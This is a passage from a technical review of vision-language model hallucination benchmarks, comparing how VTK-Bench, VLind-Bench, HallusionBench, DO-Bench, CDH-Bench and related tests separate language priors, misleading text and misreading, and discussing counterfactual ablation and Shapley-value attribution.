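| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 98.0% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 47.8% |
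| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 93.7% | 42.5% | 9.6% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95.3% | 37.6% | 14.7% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.0% | 34.2% | 13.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 95.7% | 17.9% | 39.6% | 42.5% |

Every model's answers matched the prior more often than they matched the misleading text, and for 10 of the 11 models the gap was more than 10 percentage points. Lu and colleagues conclude that language priors are the main problem.

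In the Qwen3-VL family, the text share fell steadily with size, from 39.6% at 2 billion parameters to 6.5% at 32 billion. The paper's discussion gives 7.1% for the largest model, but that is its soft score. The prior share rose from 42.5% to 47.7% between the two smallest models, then fell to 33.8% and 29.6%. The rise could be chance, because with about 570 answers per model, treated as independent, the margin of error on that difference is almost 6 points. The overall fall is too large for chance to explain.

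The soft scores rank the models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.99, but give text slightly more weight in eight of the 11 models. For example, Qwen3.8-27B chose the text's answer 1.8% of the time, but the text's average soft score was 5.9%.

### Could the models read the unusual pictures?

All of this depends on whether the model can see what is in the unusual pictures. The first screen doesn't test that, because it uses the ordinary picture. A model that can't count eight propellers could still pass the screen by answering 4, then answer 4 again in the conflict stages as its best guess. Lu and colleagues would count this as a language prior, which is true in the sense that the prior supplied the number, but fixing the error would require improving the model's vision.

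A model may be able to pass the first screen without using the picture, because the text also suggests the right answer. When Luo and colleagues gave GPT-4o their original questions without pictures, it got 92.33% of the ordinary answers right. The high pass rates in VTK-Bench are therefore weak evidence that the models perceive images well.

There is also no category for misreading the image. The three shares always add up to 100%, so every mistake counts as text or prior. If a model miscounts eight propellers as six in the first conflict stage, that counts as text-context bias. Choosing the text's answer in both stages would be stronger evidence of that bias, because a model that was only misreading would have to mistake eight for six and then six for eight. But Lu and colleagues score the two answers separately, and this check wouldn't help distinguish misreading from reliance on the prior,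 because the prior's answer is the same in both stages.

An older benchmark screens for perception on the unusual picture itself. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *VLind-Bench*, used 302 sets of statements and 2,576 images. One picture shows the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. A model goes through four tests:

1. **Knowledge:** With an ordinary picture, it has to judge from common sense whether the statue holds a torch or a sword.
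2. **Perception:** With the unusual picture, it has to accept "There is Statue of Liberty" and reject "There is umbrella".
3. **Willingness to contradict common sense:** It receives the unusual picture and a sentence stating that the statue holds a sword, and has to follow that sentence.
4. **Language prior:** It has to judge the same statements from the unusual picture alone.

In each test, the model has to judge both a true statement and a false one correctly, so one that always answers "true" fails. The final score is:

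language-prior score = samples that pass test 4 / samples that pass tests 1 to 3

A higher score means less reliance on the prior. Screening out samples that failed the earlier tests can change the results considerably. LLaVA-1.5-13B and InstructBLIP-7B both passed the fourth test on about 21% of all samples, but after screening, LLaVA scored 42.0% and InstructBLIP 14.6%. GPT-4o scored 89.8%.

The perception test is still too easy because it checks only whether the model recognises the main object. A model might recognise the statue but not the sword. This may partly explain why GPT-4o scored only 61.0% on questions about weight, which is hard to show in a picture.

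*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) applies a stricter screen. It uses 469 pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and analyses only those for which the model names the unusual colour when asked about the picture and the usual colour when asked about strawberries in general. The model has therefore shown that it can recognise the colour in the picture.

Adding this screen to VTK-Bench would also remove errors caused by the prior, though. If a model answers 4 to a neutral question about a drone with eight propellers, it may have miscounted or relied on the prior, and the screen would remove the sample in either case. The remaining samples would be a good test of whether misleading text can change a correct reading, but a much poorer measure of how often the prior alone leads to a wrong answer.

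### A preference for option A

The order of the options is a separate problem. Option A is the correct answer in both screens and matches the prior in both conflict stages, so a model that always answered A would pass both screens on every sample and receive a language-prior score of 100%.

Lu and colleagues cite research on this kind of bias and explain that the options change roles between stages. In the conflict stages, however, only B and C swap roles. This makes the comparison between image and text fair, but a preference for the letter A could still raise the prior score. The soft scores have the same problem, because such a preference would also raise A's probability. They report no run with the options in another order, and no test of whether the models could read the unusual pictures.

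How much a model's bias towards particular answer options matters probably depends on the model and the difficulty of the question. Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, balanced the position of the right answer and tested three models on easy, medium and hard questions. On hard questions, LLaVA-v1.5-13B chose A nearly three times as often as A was correct. InternVL2.5-8B had only a slight preference for A, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B favoured C, or D when the options were in reverse order. All three were fairly balanced on easy questions. A preference for A might therefore appear mainly when a model can't read the picture, in which case a wrong answer would reflect both problems.

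Other tests of option order give mixed results. Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, found that reversing the options changed between 3.5% and 36% of answers on most datasets. In *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, shuffling the options changed accuracy by only 0.33 points. These findings are compatible, because many answers can change without affecting accuracy if the gains and losses cancel out. In VTK-Bench, every extra A adds to the prior score, so the changes can't cancel out.

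Rerunning the test with the options in a different order would settle the matter. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) had a similar problem, because "left" and "above" were always option A in its main test. When the researchers reversed the options for two Qwen2.5-VL models, 11 of the 12 results moved by 5 points or less, and they reported both orders for the twelfth. This is mildly reassuring about that model family, but the task was different.

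### What other benchmarks separate

In ViLP, a test set created by Luo and colleagues, the model reads a fact before each question. The fact leads to the expected answer, so the text and prior knowledge favor the same answer and the test doesn't separate them. People correctly answered 98.33% of the questions about unusual pictures, so the pictures are clear enough for humans, but GPT-4o correctly answered only 66.17%. Luo and colleagues also removed the fact, so that only prior knowledge competed with the picture. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 56.00%, while LLaVA-1.5-13B's rose from 35.33% to 41.50%. The fact had misled LLaVA-1.5-13B but had apparently helped GPT-4o focus on the right part of the picture.

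*PhD* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses separate sets of yes-or-no questions to test the influence of text and of prior knowledge. Two sets pair everyday photos with inaccurate or plainly incorrect text, and another uses unusual pictures without added text. A model's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on questions whose answer is yes and on those whose answer is no, so a model that always says yes scores zero. Models that said yes more often ranked lower, with a rank correlation of −0.99.

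In *PhD*, misleading text lowered scores far more than unusual pictures did, the opposite of what Lu and colleagues found. LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.534 on the unusual pictures but 0.011 with incorrect text, although it was instructed to follow the image when the image and text disagreed. *PhD* tested older models than Lu and colleagues did, which may explain part of the difference between their findings.

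How plausible the text is probably matters as well. The text in VTK-Bench has to contradict both the picture and the model's expectations so that all three answers differ. It might suggest that a drone has six propellers, which is hard to believe. Retrieved text is often wrong in more plausible ways. The false sentences that Lai and Huang used matched what people would expect, and adding them cut GPT-5.1's accuracy on unusual pictures from 26% to 8%. So the low text shares in VTK-Bench show that models can resist surprising text, but may be weak evidence of how they handle text that sounds right.

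*V-FAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares these situations directly by testing 12 models at three levels. It uses 4,026 questions, half multiple-choice and half open-ended, made from about 800 groups of images. Level 1 has an unusual picture and a neutral question. Level 2 has an ordinary picture and a false statement about it. Level 3 has an unusual picture and a false statement that agrees with common expectations, so a wrong answer could come from the text, prior knowledge or both.

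Their results show how much models differ. These are some of the accuracies on the multiple-choice questions, with the average calculated over all 12 models:

| Model | Level 1: prior against image | Level 2: text against image | Level 3: text and prior against image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.1% | 78.8% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.5% | 83.1% | 77.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.2% | 59.6% | 55.0% |
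| Seed 1.6 | 62.3% | 69.9% | 50.7% |
| Average of 12 models | 74.4% | 73.3% | 70.2% |

In Wang and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell by an average of only about 4 points from level 1 to level 3, and by about 9 points on the open-ended questions, although they describe a collapse when the text and prior knowledge work together. Adding the misleading text greatly affected Seed 1.6 and barely affected GPT-5.1, while Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better with it.

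*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests the image against prior knowledge, without misleading text. It contains 300 pairs of pictures that differ only in one anomaly, such as a chicken with six wings instead of two. The multiple-choice questions have four options in random order: the answer for the unusual picture, the answer for the ordinary one, and two other wrong answers. On these questions, eight leading models averaged 66.9% for the unusual pictures, about 25 points lower than for the ordinary ones. On yes-or-no questions, they averaged 75.2% for the unusual pictures, about 16 points lower than for the ordinary ones.

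The two extra options allow a rough check for misreading. If a model only misread pictures and its errors fell evenly on the three wrong answers, about a third would match the expected answer. The share was between 58% and 86%, depending on the model. For Kimi K2.5, 30 of 31 errors about attributes such as colour matched the expected answer, which strongly suggests that the model relied on prior knowledge. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, only 9 of 21 counting errors matched it, so many of those errors may have been ordinary miscounts. The check is imperfect because misreadings don't fall evenly on the wrong answers. For example, a miscount of six fingers is likely to be five, which is also the expected answer.

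Chen and colleagues argue that if a model gets the ordinary picture right and the unusual one wrong, the best explanation is that prior knowledge overrode the visual input. But a model that ignored both pictures and always gave the expected answer would produce the same result. The first screen of VTK-Bench has the same weakness.

*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) offers some evidence that the models see more than they report. When its researchers drew eight answers per CDH-Bench question instead of one, the chance that at least one was right rose by 15 to 22 points. They concluded that the visual evidence was available but suppressed. That may be true, but eight tries would also help a model that was guessing. *See, Think, Use* (2026) instead adds two questions per item to distinguish failing to see something from failing to use it. It finds that models fail to use what they see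 in pictures that contradict a common expectation.

CDH-Bench also provides a partial check on the option-order problem, because it includes four of the same Qwen3-VL models and shuffles its options. From the published figures, the share of unusual pictures for which each model chose the expected answer can be compared with its prior share in VTK-Bench:

| Model | Prior share in VTK-Bench | Expected answers in CDH-Bench |
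|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 42.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 47.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.8% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 29.6% | 45.7% |

The expected answer is common in both VTK-Bench and CDH-Bench, so a preference for the letter A is unlikely to explain most of the prior score in VTK-Bench. However, the improvement with size is much smaller in CDH-Bench, and misreading affects both benchmarks, so this comparison can't rule it out.

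The six benchmarks separate the sources in different ways:

| Benchmark | What competes with the image | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| VTK-Bench (Lu and colleagues) | Text and prior, each with its own answer | Three options, with the prior always A |
| VLind-Bench (Lee and colleagues) | Prior | True or false |
| ViLP (Luo and colleagues) | Text and prior together, or prior alone | One word |
| PhD (Liu and colleagues) | Text or prior, in separate sets | Yes or no |
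| V-FAT (Wang and colleagues) | Prior, text, or both together | Multiple choice and open-ended |
| CDH-Bench (Chen and colleagues) | Prior | Yes or no, and four shuffled options |

### From forced choices to free-form answers

Forced choice is a good way to compare models on the same conflict if the options rotate and the models can read the pictures. It is less useful for estimating how often each kind of error occurs when a model writes freely, because the options influence the answer. A model that is uncertain about the number of propellers in a picture might write "several" in a free answer, but when it has to choose between 4, 6 and 8, its guess looks like a preference for one source.

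Wang and colleagues measured this effect in both formats. In multiple-choice questions, 31.9% of answers matched the misleading text or prior, compared with 17.1% in open-ended ones. Other errors made up about 9% of the multiple-choice answers and 33.3% of the open-ended ones. The exact numbers need some caution because the shares of correct answers in this breakdown (59.0% and 49.5%) are lower than the averages in the main results (about 73% and 61%), and the paper doesn't explain why. Still, offering the misleading answer as an option clearly makes models choose it more often, and many open-ended errors don't match any source that the evaluator prepared.

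Conflicts are also much more common in these tests than in ordinary use, so a prior share of 30% doesn't mean that priors cause 30% of hallucinations. The image, the text and the model's prior knowledge disagree in every VTK-Bench conflict question, but they mostly agree for a typical photo and passage. If they disagreed about 2% of a model's claims, and the model followed its prior in 30% of those cases, the prior would cause errors of this kind in only 0.6% of all claims.

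*Seeing is Believing* (2026) makes its pictures more realistic by using rare but real scenes, such as a black swan, instead of impossible ones. But its annotators still write each question so that the expected answer is wrong, which means its error rates don't apply to everyday photos either.

These tests also cover only claims that the image can confirm or refute. No photo of the kettle shows where it was made, so "made in Germany" can't conflict with the image, and the tests wouldn't count it. They could therefore overstate the role of priors in claims about visible things and still miss many errors that priors cause.

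## Tests that change one input and hold the rest fixed

An evaluator can test any claim, including one that no photo could settle, by changing one input and running the model again. Suppose a model given the photo of the red kettle and the passage that calls it blue answers "blue". The evaluator deletes the passage, keeps the photo, question and settings the same, and gets "red", so the error depended on the passage. If the model still says "made in Germany" when each input is removed in turn, neither input was necessary for that error, and a language prior becomes a more likely explanation.

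Chance can spoil the comparison. If a model wrongly says "blue" in 70% of runs with or without the passage, comparing one run of each will show the error disappearing 21% of the time. Evaluators can reduce this problem by setting the temperature to zero or repeating each condition many times. An error can also disappear because the model drops the subject. Without the passage, a model describing the kettle might not mention capacity at all, so neither "2 litres" nor any other figure would appear. Evaluators can avoid this by asking in both conditions how many litres the kettle holds.

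The instructions also have to match the inputs. If the prompt still tells the model to use a passage the evaluator has removed, the confusing instruction may affect the answer. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of whether models correctly report which input they relied on, therefore also removes mentions of the missing input from the task description.

*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) compares three ways to remove an image in LLaVA-1.5: replacing the model's internal version of the image with zeros, replacing it with a learned signal for "no image", and shuffling its parts. Zeros and the learned signal gave similar results. Shuffling was less informative, probably because a shuffled image still contains usable information, such as the color of a red kettle.

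If a model makes the same error after the image is removed, it may have misread the image the first time and guessed the same answer the second time. Models often answer image questions confidently with no image, but *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the same mechanism is only hypothesized to operate when they have one.

### HallusionBench and its paired questions

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is an early benchmark built on comparisons like these. It contains 165 original images, 181 versions edited by hand, and 1,129 yes-or-no questions arranged in 455 pairs. Just over half the questions, such as whether two orange circles are the same size, need an image. For these, each pair asks the same question about an original image and an edited one. A model might answer the other questions from memory, such as whether New Mexico is larger than Texas. For these, each pair compares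 the model's answer without an image to its answer with a chart, table or map, which may be edited.

The researchers sort failures into "language hallucination", where the model draws a conclusion without relevant visual input, and "visual illusion", where it misreads the image. The diagnosis depends on both answers in the pair:

| First answer | Second answer | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Original image: right | Edited image: wrong, same answer | Language hallucination |
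| Original image: right | Edited image: wrong, different answer | Visual illusion |
| Original image: right | Edited image: uncertain | Visual illusion |
| Original image: wrong or uncertain | Any | Visual illusion |
| No image: right | Edited image: wrong, same answer | Language hallucination |
| No image: right | Edited image: wrong, different answer | Visual illusion |
| No image: right | Unedited image: wrong | Visual illusion |
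| No image: wrong | With image: right | Language hallucination |
| No image: wrong | With image: wrong, same answer | Language hallucination |
| No image: wrong | With image: wrong, different answer | Mixed |
| No image: uncertain | With image: wrong or uncertain | Visual illusion |

In one pair, GPT-4V correctly answered a question about how far north Delaware is without seeing a map. It gave the same answer when shown a map with Delaware and Arizona swapped, so the rule counts the second answer as a language hallucination. When people graded the answers, this method classified 22% of GPT-4V's failures as language hallucinations, 46% as visual illusions and 32% as mixed. For LLaVA-1.5, the split was 26%, 51% and 23%.

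The rule is flawed because the questions have only two definite answers. Suppose a model correctly says that two circles are the same size, and the researchers then enlarge one of them. The only wrong answer is now to repeat that they are the same size, so the rule attributes the error to language even if the model couldn't see the difference. If an edit leaves the right answer unchanged, the model can only be wrong by changing its answer, so the rule attributes the error to vision. Unless a grader rejects the model's explanation, the diagnosis therefore depends on how the researchers edited the picture, not on why the model failed.

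A model can also repeat its answer even when it did see the change. In an example from *ReactBench*, which also uses edited pictures, a model noticed the altered attribute early in its reasoning but then argued for the usual one instead.

The diagnosis is even less informative for a model that is close to guessing. Random guessing got every version of a question right 15.6% of the time, compared with 31.4% for GPT-4V and 5.9% for Qwen-VL. Under the rule, 88% of Qwen-VL's failures counted as vision errors and under 1% as language errors, but a model that does worse than chance probably has a more basic problem. Guan and colleagues warn that the diagnosis is less useful for models that fail their simpler tests for consistency and a habit of saying yes.

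### DO-Bench and degrees of change

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DO-Bench*, released in April 2026, change the inputs by degrees, which gives more information than a single switch. They used an image generator to create 124 scenes. Each scene contains an object that doesn't usually belong there, and the researchers edited out another object that does. In a kitchen, for example, a trumpet might be present and the kettle missing. The model has to say whether a given object is in the picture, and each scene provides ten questions:

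| Object | View | Misleading text | Right answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual and present | Whole picture | Four strengths, including none | Yes | 4 |
| Expected but absent | Whole picture | Four strengths, including none | No | 4 |
| Unusual and present | The object and things near it | None | Yes | 1 |
| Unusual and present | The object alone | None | Yes | 1 |

At level 0, the prompt contains only the question. At levels 1 to 3, the question follows the statement "there is no trumpet in the image", introduced by "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain". Wang and colleagues give the wording only for objects that are present. If a kettle is missing, the text presumably claims that it is there, since "there is no kettle" would be true and would help the model.

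The researchers call this text a "contextual prior", but it is part of the prompt, so the test measures text-context bias rather than a language prior. It measures one form of that bias, because the sentence expresses a user's opinion, not a fact from a document.

#### The two scores

The first score, PerceptionAbility, uses the two closer views. FN is the false-negative rate, the percentage of present objects that the model says are absent:

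PerceptionAbility = 100 − ½ [FN(object and surroundings) + FN(object alone)]

The second, PriorRobust, uses the whole picture and all four strengths of text. If e₀ to e₃ are the error rates at levels 0 to 3, written as fractions, the average area under the error curve is:

area = (½e₀ + e₁ + e₂ + ½e₃) / 3

The researchers calculate one area from false negatives for present objects and another from false positives for absent objects, and then combine them:

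PriorRobust = 100 × [1 − ½ (area for present objects + area for absent objects)]

Suppose that as the text gets stronger, a model misses 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% of present objects and reports 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of absent objects as present. The areas under these two error curves are 0.317 and 0.125, so PriorRobust is 77.9.

Neither score isolates the effect of a change. A model with a 40% error rate at every level would be unaffected by the text, but its PriorRobust score would be 60. Subtracting the error rate at level 0 from the rate at level 3 would measure the text's effect. In the example, certain-sounding text adds 50 points to the error rate for present objects and 15 points for absent ones. PerceptionAbility leaves out results on the whole picture, so it doesn't show how much a closer view helped.

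PerceptionAbility has a more serious problem, because it only includes objects that are present. A model that always answers yes would score 100 without looking at anything. The published precision and recall make it possible to work out how often each model said yes about absent objects, which is the last column here:

| Model | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust | Yes answers about absent objects |
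|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.74 | 91.45 | 19% |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 89.12 | 36.70 | 48% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 89.11 | 8.39 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.71 | 81.45 | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.50 | 84.64 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.05 | 61.62 | 3% |

The old InstructBLIP-7B's score of 89.11 for perceiving objects, slightly above GPT-5.2's, is very weak evidence of good vision because the model said yes about almost every absent object. Even if the misleading text fooled it every time, it must also have said yes about at least 73% of the absent objects when there was no such text. Gemini may also lead GPT-5.2 on this score partly because Gemini says yes more readily. Adding close-ups of places where the object is missing would fix the metric.

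A high PriorRobust score is harder to get by default, since always saying yes or always saying no scores 50. InstructBLIP-7B scored only 8.39. When given the whole picture, it said yes to only about 20% of the objects that were present but 93% of those that were absent, so it mostly answered as the misleading text suggested. GPT-5.2 and Gemini followed the text much less often.

For GPT-5.2, Claude, Gemini and Qwen, the published precision, recall and share of yes answers fit nine questions per scene instead of ten, as if one question about the absent object were missing. The paper doesn't explain this, and it could affect these models' PriorRobust scores, so the comparison between models needs some caution.

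#### Changing the text and the view together

The researchers tested four InternVL2.5 models on every combination of text strength and view of an object that was in the image, for 12 conditions in all. Closer views always reduced the number of missed objects when the text was held fixed, and stronger text increased that number when the view was held fixed. Text could therefore still lead a model to report an object as absent even when the model could detect it in a close-up, so better vision alone wouldn't remove the error.

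For most models, the text had about the same effect in each view, which suggests that the effects of text and view are roughly additive. The 4-billion-parameter model was an exception because it missed nearly all objects in every view when the text was strongest. Once the error rate is near 100%, the test can't measure any further effect.

The exact scores depend on the wording and on the margin around the object. With a second set of misleading sentences, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's PriorRobust rose from about 62 to 73, although the ranking of the nine models in this check changed little. A wider margin lowered Qwen2.5-VL-32B's PerceptionAbility from 84 to 77. Visible traces of editing had no significant link with false positives, and a repeat of the test with 50 real photos showed the same trends.

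### False sentences and staged answers

Lai and Huang test more realistic text than a user's bare assertion. Their 998 cases, from September 2026, consist of the 499 pictures of odd scenes mentioned earlier and 499 ordinary photos for comparison. For each picture, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question, a true sentence, a false one and an unrelated one. Changing only the sentence should then measure the effect of the text.

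The researchers also varied when the model received the sentence. In the staged method, the model first describes the picture without being given the sentence. In a second call, it receives the description, the sentence and the question, but not the picture, and answers the question. For comparison, the researchers scored the description alone as an answer, and they ran a version in which the first call also included the sentence. They also tried step-by-step reasoning and a stronger instruction to trust the picture.

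These are the scores for odd scenes. The model received no sentence in the "Image only" and "Description alone" columns, and a false one in the other three:

| Model | Image only | Image and false text | Description alone | Two calls, text in both | Two calls, text only in the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 49.7% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 56.3% | 66.7% | 54.9% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
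| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 35.9% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 39.7% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 32.5% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 48.3% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

Most of GPT-5.1's errors in the joint condition can't be attributed to the false text, because they were already there with the image alone. The model's score fell from 26.3% with the image alone to 7.9% with the false text added. It can't have lost more than the 26.3 points it had, so at least 71% of its 92.1-point shortfall from a perfect score existed before the text was added.

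#### Why false text seemed to help

Adding a false sentence raised the other five models' scores, with Claude Sonnet 4.5's rising from 8.6% to 52.3%. Unmatched prompts are a likelier explanation than false information improving a model's vision that much. The image-only prompt included an instruction to answer based on the image. The prompt with text added an instruction to prioritise the visual evidence if the image and text conflicted.

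Many of the questions ask what is usual. For a picture of ice cream in a microwave, one question asks what food is usually heated in a microwave. The expected answer is "ice cream", but "leftovers" is a sensible answer to the question as written. The instruction about conflicts tells the model that the question is about this picture, so it might raise the score whatever the sentence said.

Comparing true and false sentences avoids the mismatch, since both used the same prompt. GPT-5.1 scored 17.8% with true text and 7.9% with false text, a smaller drop than the one from 26.3%. The other five models scored 11 to 23 points higher with false text than with true text. The instruction could explain this too, because it doesn't apply when a true sentence doesn't conflict with the picture, and the model may then go back to answering what is usual. Lai and Huang describe the low scores with true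 text as interference from the text, but the wording of the questions may explain much of it.

The ordinary photos provide better evidence that false text harms GPT-5.1, because the usual answer is also the visible one. Its score on these photos fell from 64.0% without text to 39.1% with a false sentence, even though the second prompt included an instruction to trust the image.

#### What the staged method changes

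The staged method raised GPT-5.1's score to 84.2%, but it changed both the timing of the text and the instructions. The second call's prompt includes an instruction to answer about this image and not about what is typical, which removes the ambiguity in the questions. A simpler pair of calls without that instruction scored only 11.8%. A single GPT-5.1 call with instructions to list the visual and textual evidence separately, and then answer about the specific image, scored 73.5%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the instructions.

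The fairest test of timing compares the last two columns of the table, which differ in whether the first call includes the sentence. Withholding it raised GPT-5.1's score by 20.5 points and four other models' scores by 3.5 to 8.2 points, but lowered Kimi-K2.5's by about 5. The first prompts also differ in that the one with the sentence encourages the model to use it, so some of GPT-5.1's gain may come from dropping that encouragement.

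#### A different writer for the text

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 100 of the odd-scene cases, keeping the pictures and the expected answers. With false text, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% on the rewritten cases, against 7.9% on the original 499. Gemini 3 Flash may have written more persuasive falsehoods than GPT-4o, but that can't explain the whole difference, because GPT-5.1's score with *true* text also rose, from 17.8% to 93.0%. It is unclear from the paper whether GPT-4o rewrote the questions as well. If it did, clearer questions could account for much of the difference.

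Replacing true text with false text lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by 25 points on the rewritten cases and by 10 points on the originals. The drop was larger on the rewritten cases because the model scored higher on them and had more correct answers to lose. Looking only at accuracy with false text gives the impression that false text affected the rewritten cases less.

The strength of the false text also mattered. GPT-5.1 scored 39.1% with a hedged version of the original false sentence and 48.3% with a less detailed one. The three versions differ in length, detail, hedging and how directly they refer to the image, so it's unclear from the experiment which of these differences affected the score. DO-Bench changes only how certain the text sounds, which makes its results easier to interpret but its text less like what a search engine returns.

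### When two inputs cause the same error

Removing one input at a time can give misleading results if two inputs contribute to an error. Suppose a photo shows the red kettle in light so dim that its colour is hard to make out, and the passage calls it blue. The model outputs "blue" only if both problems are present. Replacing the photo with a clear one or removing the passage changes the output to "red".

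Now suppose the photo is clear but includes a price tag that reads "blue kettle", and the model believes either the tag or the passage. The evaluator can test all four combinations in both situations, covering the tag or substituting a clear photo to correct the image:

| Misleading inputs | Dim photo and passage | Price tag and passage |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Red | Red |
| Image only | Red | Blue |
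| Passage only | Red | Blue |
| Both | Blue | Blue |

With the dim photo, correcting either input fixes the error. If the evaluator blames each input for every error that correcting it fixes, the image and the passage each get 100% of the blame, for a total of 200%. With the price tag, correcting only one input doesn't fix the error, so each gets 0%, even though correcting both would fix it.

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, discuss the same problem with two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest. In one version both matches are needed to burn it down, and in the other either is enough. They count each match as a cause in both versions. Their definition allows the test to be run under changed circumstances. When either match is enough, the fire would have depended on the first if the second hadn't been lit. They add conditions so that this doesn't count irrelevant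 events as causes.

An evaluator therefore has to test the passage both with and without the misleading tag. If the error persists when either input is removed alone, removing both shows whether each was enough to cause the error or whether it depends on neither. A developer can fix the dim-photo error by improving either input, but has to address both the tag and the passage to fix an error that each can cause alone.

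### Dividing the blame with Shapley values

To report shares that add up to 100%, an evaluator needs a convention for dividing the joint effect. Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, are the usual choice. The Shapley value of an input is its average effect when one adds the inputs in every possible order. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, give the general formula for N inputs:

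φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is a set of inputs that doesn't include input i, |S| is its size, v(S) is the result with only those inputs present, and the sum covers every such set. The Shapley value is the only method that meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the total effect, inputs with identical effects get equal shares, an input that never changes anything gets zero, and when two results are added together, each input's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two results.

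With only an image and a passage, there are two possible orders, so the image's value is:

φ(image) = ½ [v(image) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(passage)]

If v is 1 when the model outputs "blue" and 0 when it outputs "red", the dim photo gets ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. The price tag gets ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. The passage also gets ½ in each case, so the blame is split 50:50 both times, even though the two cases need different repairs.

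The missing information is in the interaction, which is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't explain:

interaction = v(both) − v(image) − v(passage) + v(neither)

The interaction term is +1 for the dim photo, where the inputs work only together, and −1 for the price tag, where they duplicate each other. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the term separately for this reason, whereas Shapley values split it equally between the inputs.

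Real models usually give a mixture of answers, so the evaluator can use the share of runs that produce the error. Suppose a model says "blue" in 5% of runs with neither misleading input, 15% with the misleading image, 45% with the misleading passage and 85% with both. The results depend on the convention:

| Method | Image | Passage | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add each input alone | 10 points | 40 points | – | 50 points |
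| Remove each input from the pair | 40 points | 70 points | – | 110 points |
| Shapley values | 25 points | 55 points | – | 80 points |
| Interaction kept separate | 10 points | 40 points | 30 points | 80 points |

Together, the two misleading inputs raise the error rate by 80 points, from 5% to 85%. Only the last two methods account for exactly that amount. The remaining 5% occurs without either input, so it can't be attributed to them. It might come from a language prior, a misreading of the clear photo or chance.

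In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the equivalent calculation for removals. If D is the drop after removing an input, the image's share is ½ [D(image) + D(both) − D(passage)]. For the figures above, that is ½ (40 + 80 − 70), or 25 points again. However, their method measures the drop in the log-probability of the model's whole response rather than in how often one error appears. Changing the scale can alter the interpretation. In the example, the misleading image alone triples the rate of "blue" and the passage alone multiplies it by nine, but together they multiply it by 17, which is less than 3 × 9 = 27. The interaction is therefore positive in percentage points but negative in log-probabilities.

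#### How much the convention matters

The interaction between image and text can be large. Hasić and colleagues tested Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, a commercial model, on 47 dermatology cases, each with a photo and a written description. The interaction made up 28% to 38% of the measured effects, depending on the length of the description. Splitting it equally between the two inputs would hide how much of the effect depended on their combination.

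They also trained classifiers to depend only on the image or only on the text, so the correct attribution was known. Their method identified the right input every time, as did InterSHAP, which also separates out interactions between image and text. On the image-only classifier, an older method, MM-SHAP, ranked the image first in only 28% of tests.

MM-SHAP calculates a Shapley value for every piece of the image and text, then adds up the absolute values separately for the image and the text. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) extends the method to models that write text. Because the totals ignore signs, they measure how much the pieces of each input affect the output, but not whether that input made a wrong claim more likely. If one part of the photo raises the chance of "blue" by 30 points and another lowers it by 30, the effects cancel out, but MM-SHAP counts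 60 points for the image.

What a test measures also depends on what replaces the original input. Hasić and colleagues compare each input with an edited version that could change the model's answer, while Yuan and colleagues replace the input with padding with no content. Comparing the blue-kettle passage with one about a red kettle measures the effect of the wrong colour, whereas comparing it with padding measures the effect of having a passage at all.

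A language prior is harder to include in these calculations because an evaluator can't remove it from the input. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues instead measure how much each part of the input moves the model towards the answer it would give without the image. They tested nine models on questions adapted from VLind-Bench. Accuracy was 96% in the tenth of cases with the lowest scores for language-prior bias and 15% in the tenth with the highest. The link between score and accuracy may be weaker for ordinary photos, where the answer a model would give without the image is more often right. In retrieval systems, a high score could also mean text-context bias instead of a language prior. If the text includes a passage that calls the kettle blue, the answer without the image already reflects that passage.

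## Evidence from the model's internal computation

Changing an input and comparing the answers can miss a real effect. A model may say "blue" both with and without the kettle passage, even though the probability of "blue" has fallen from 99% to 55%. An evaluator who can read the model's token scores would notice the drop. One who can also read its internal activations can test which parts of the network contribute to the wrong answer.

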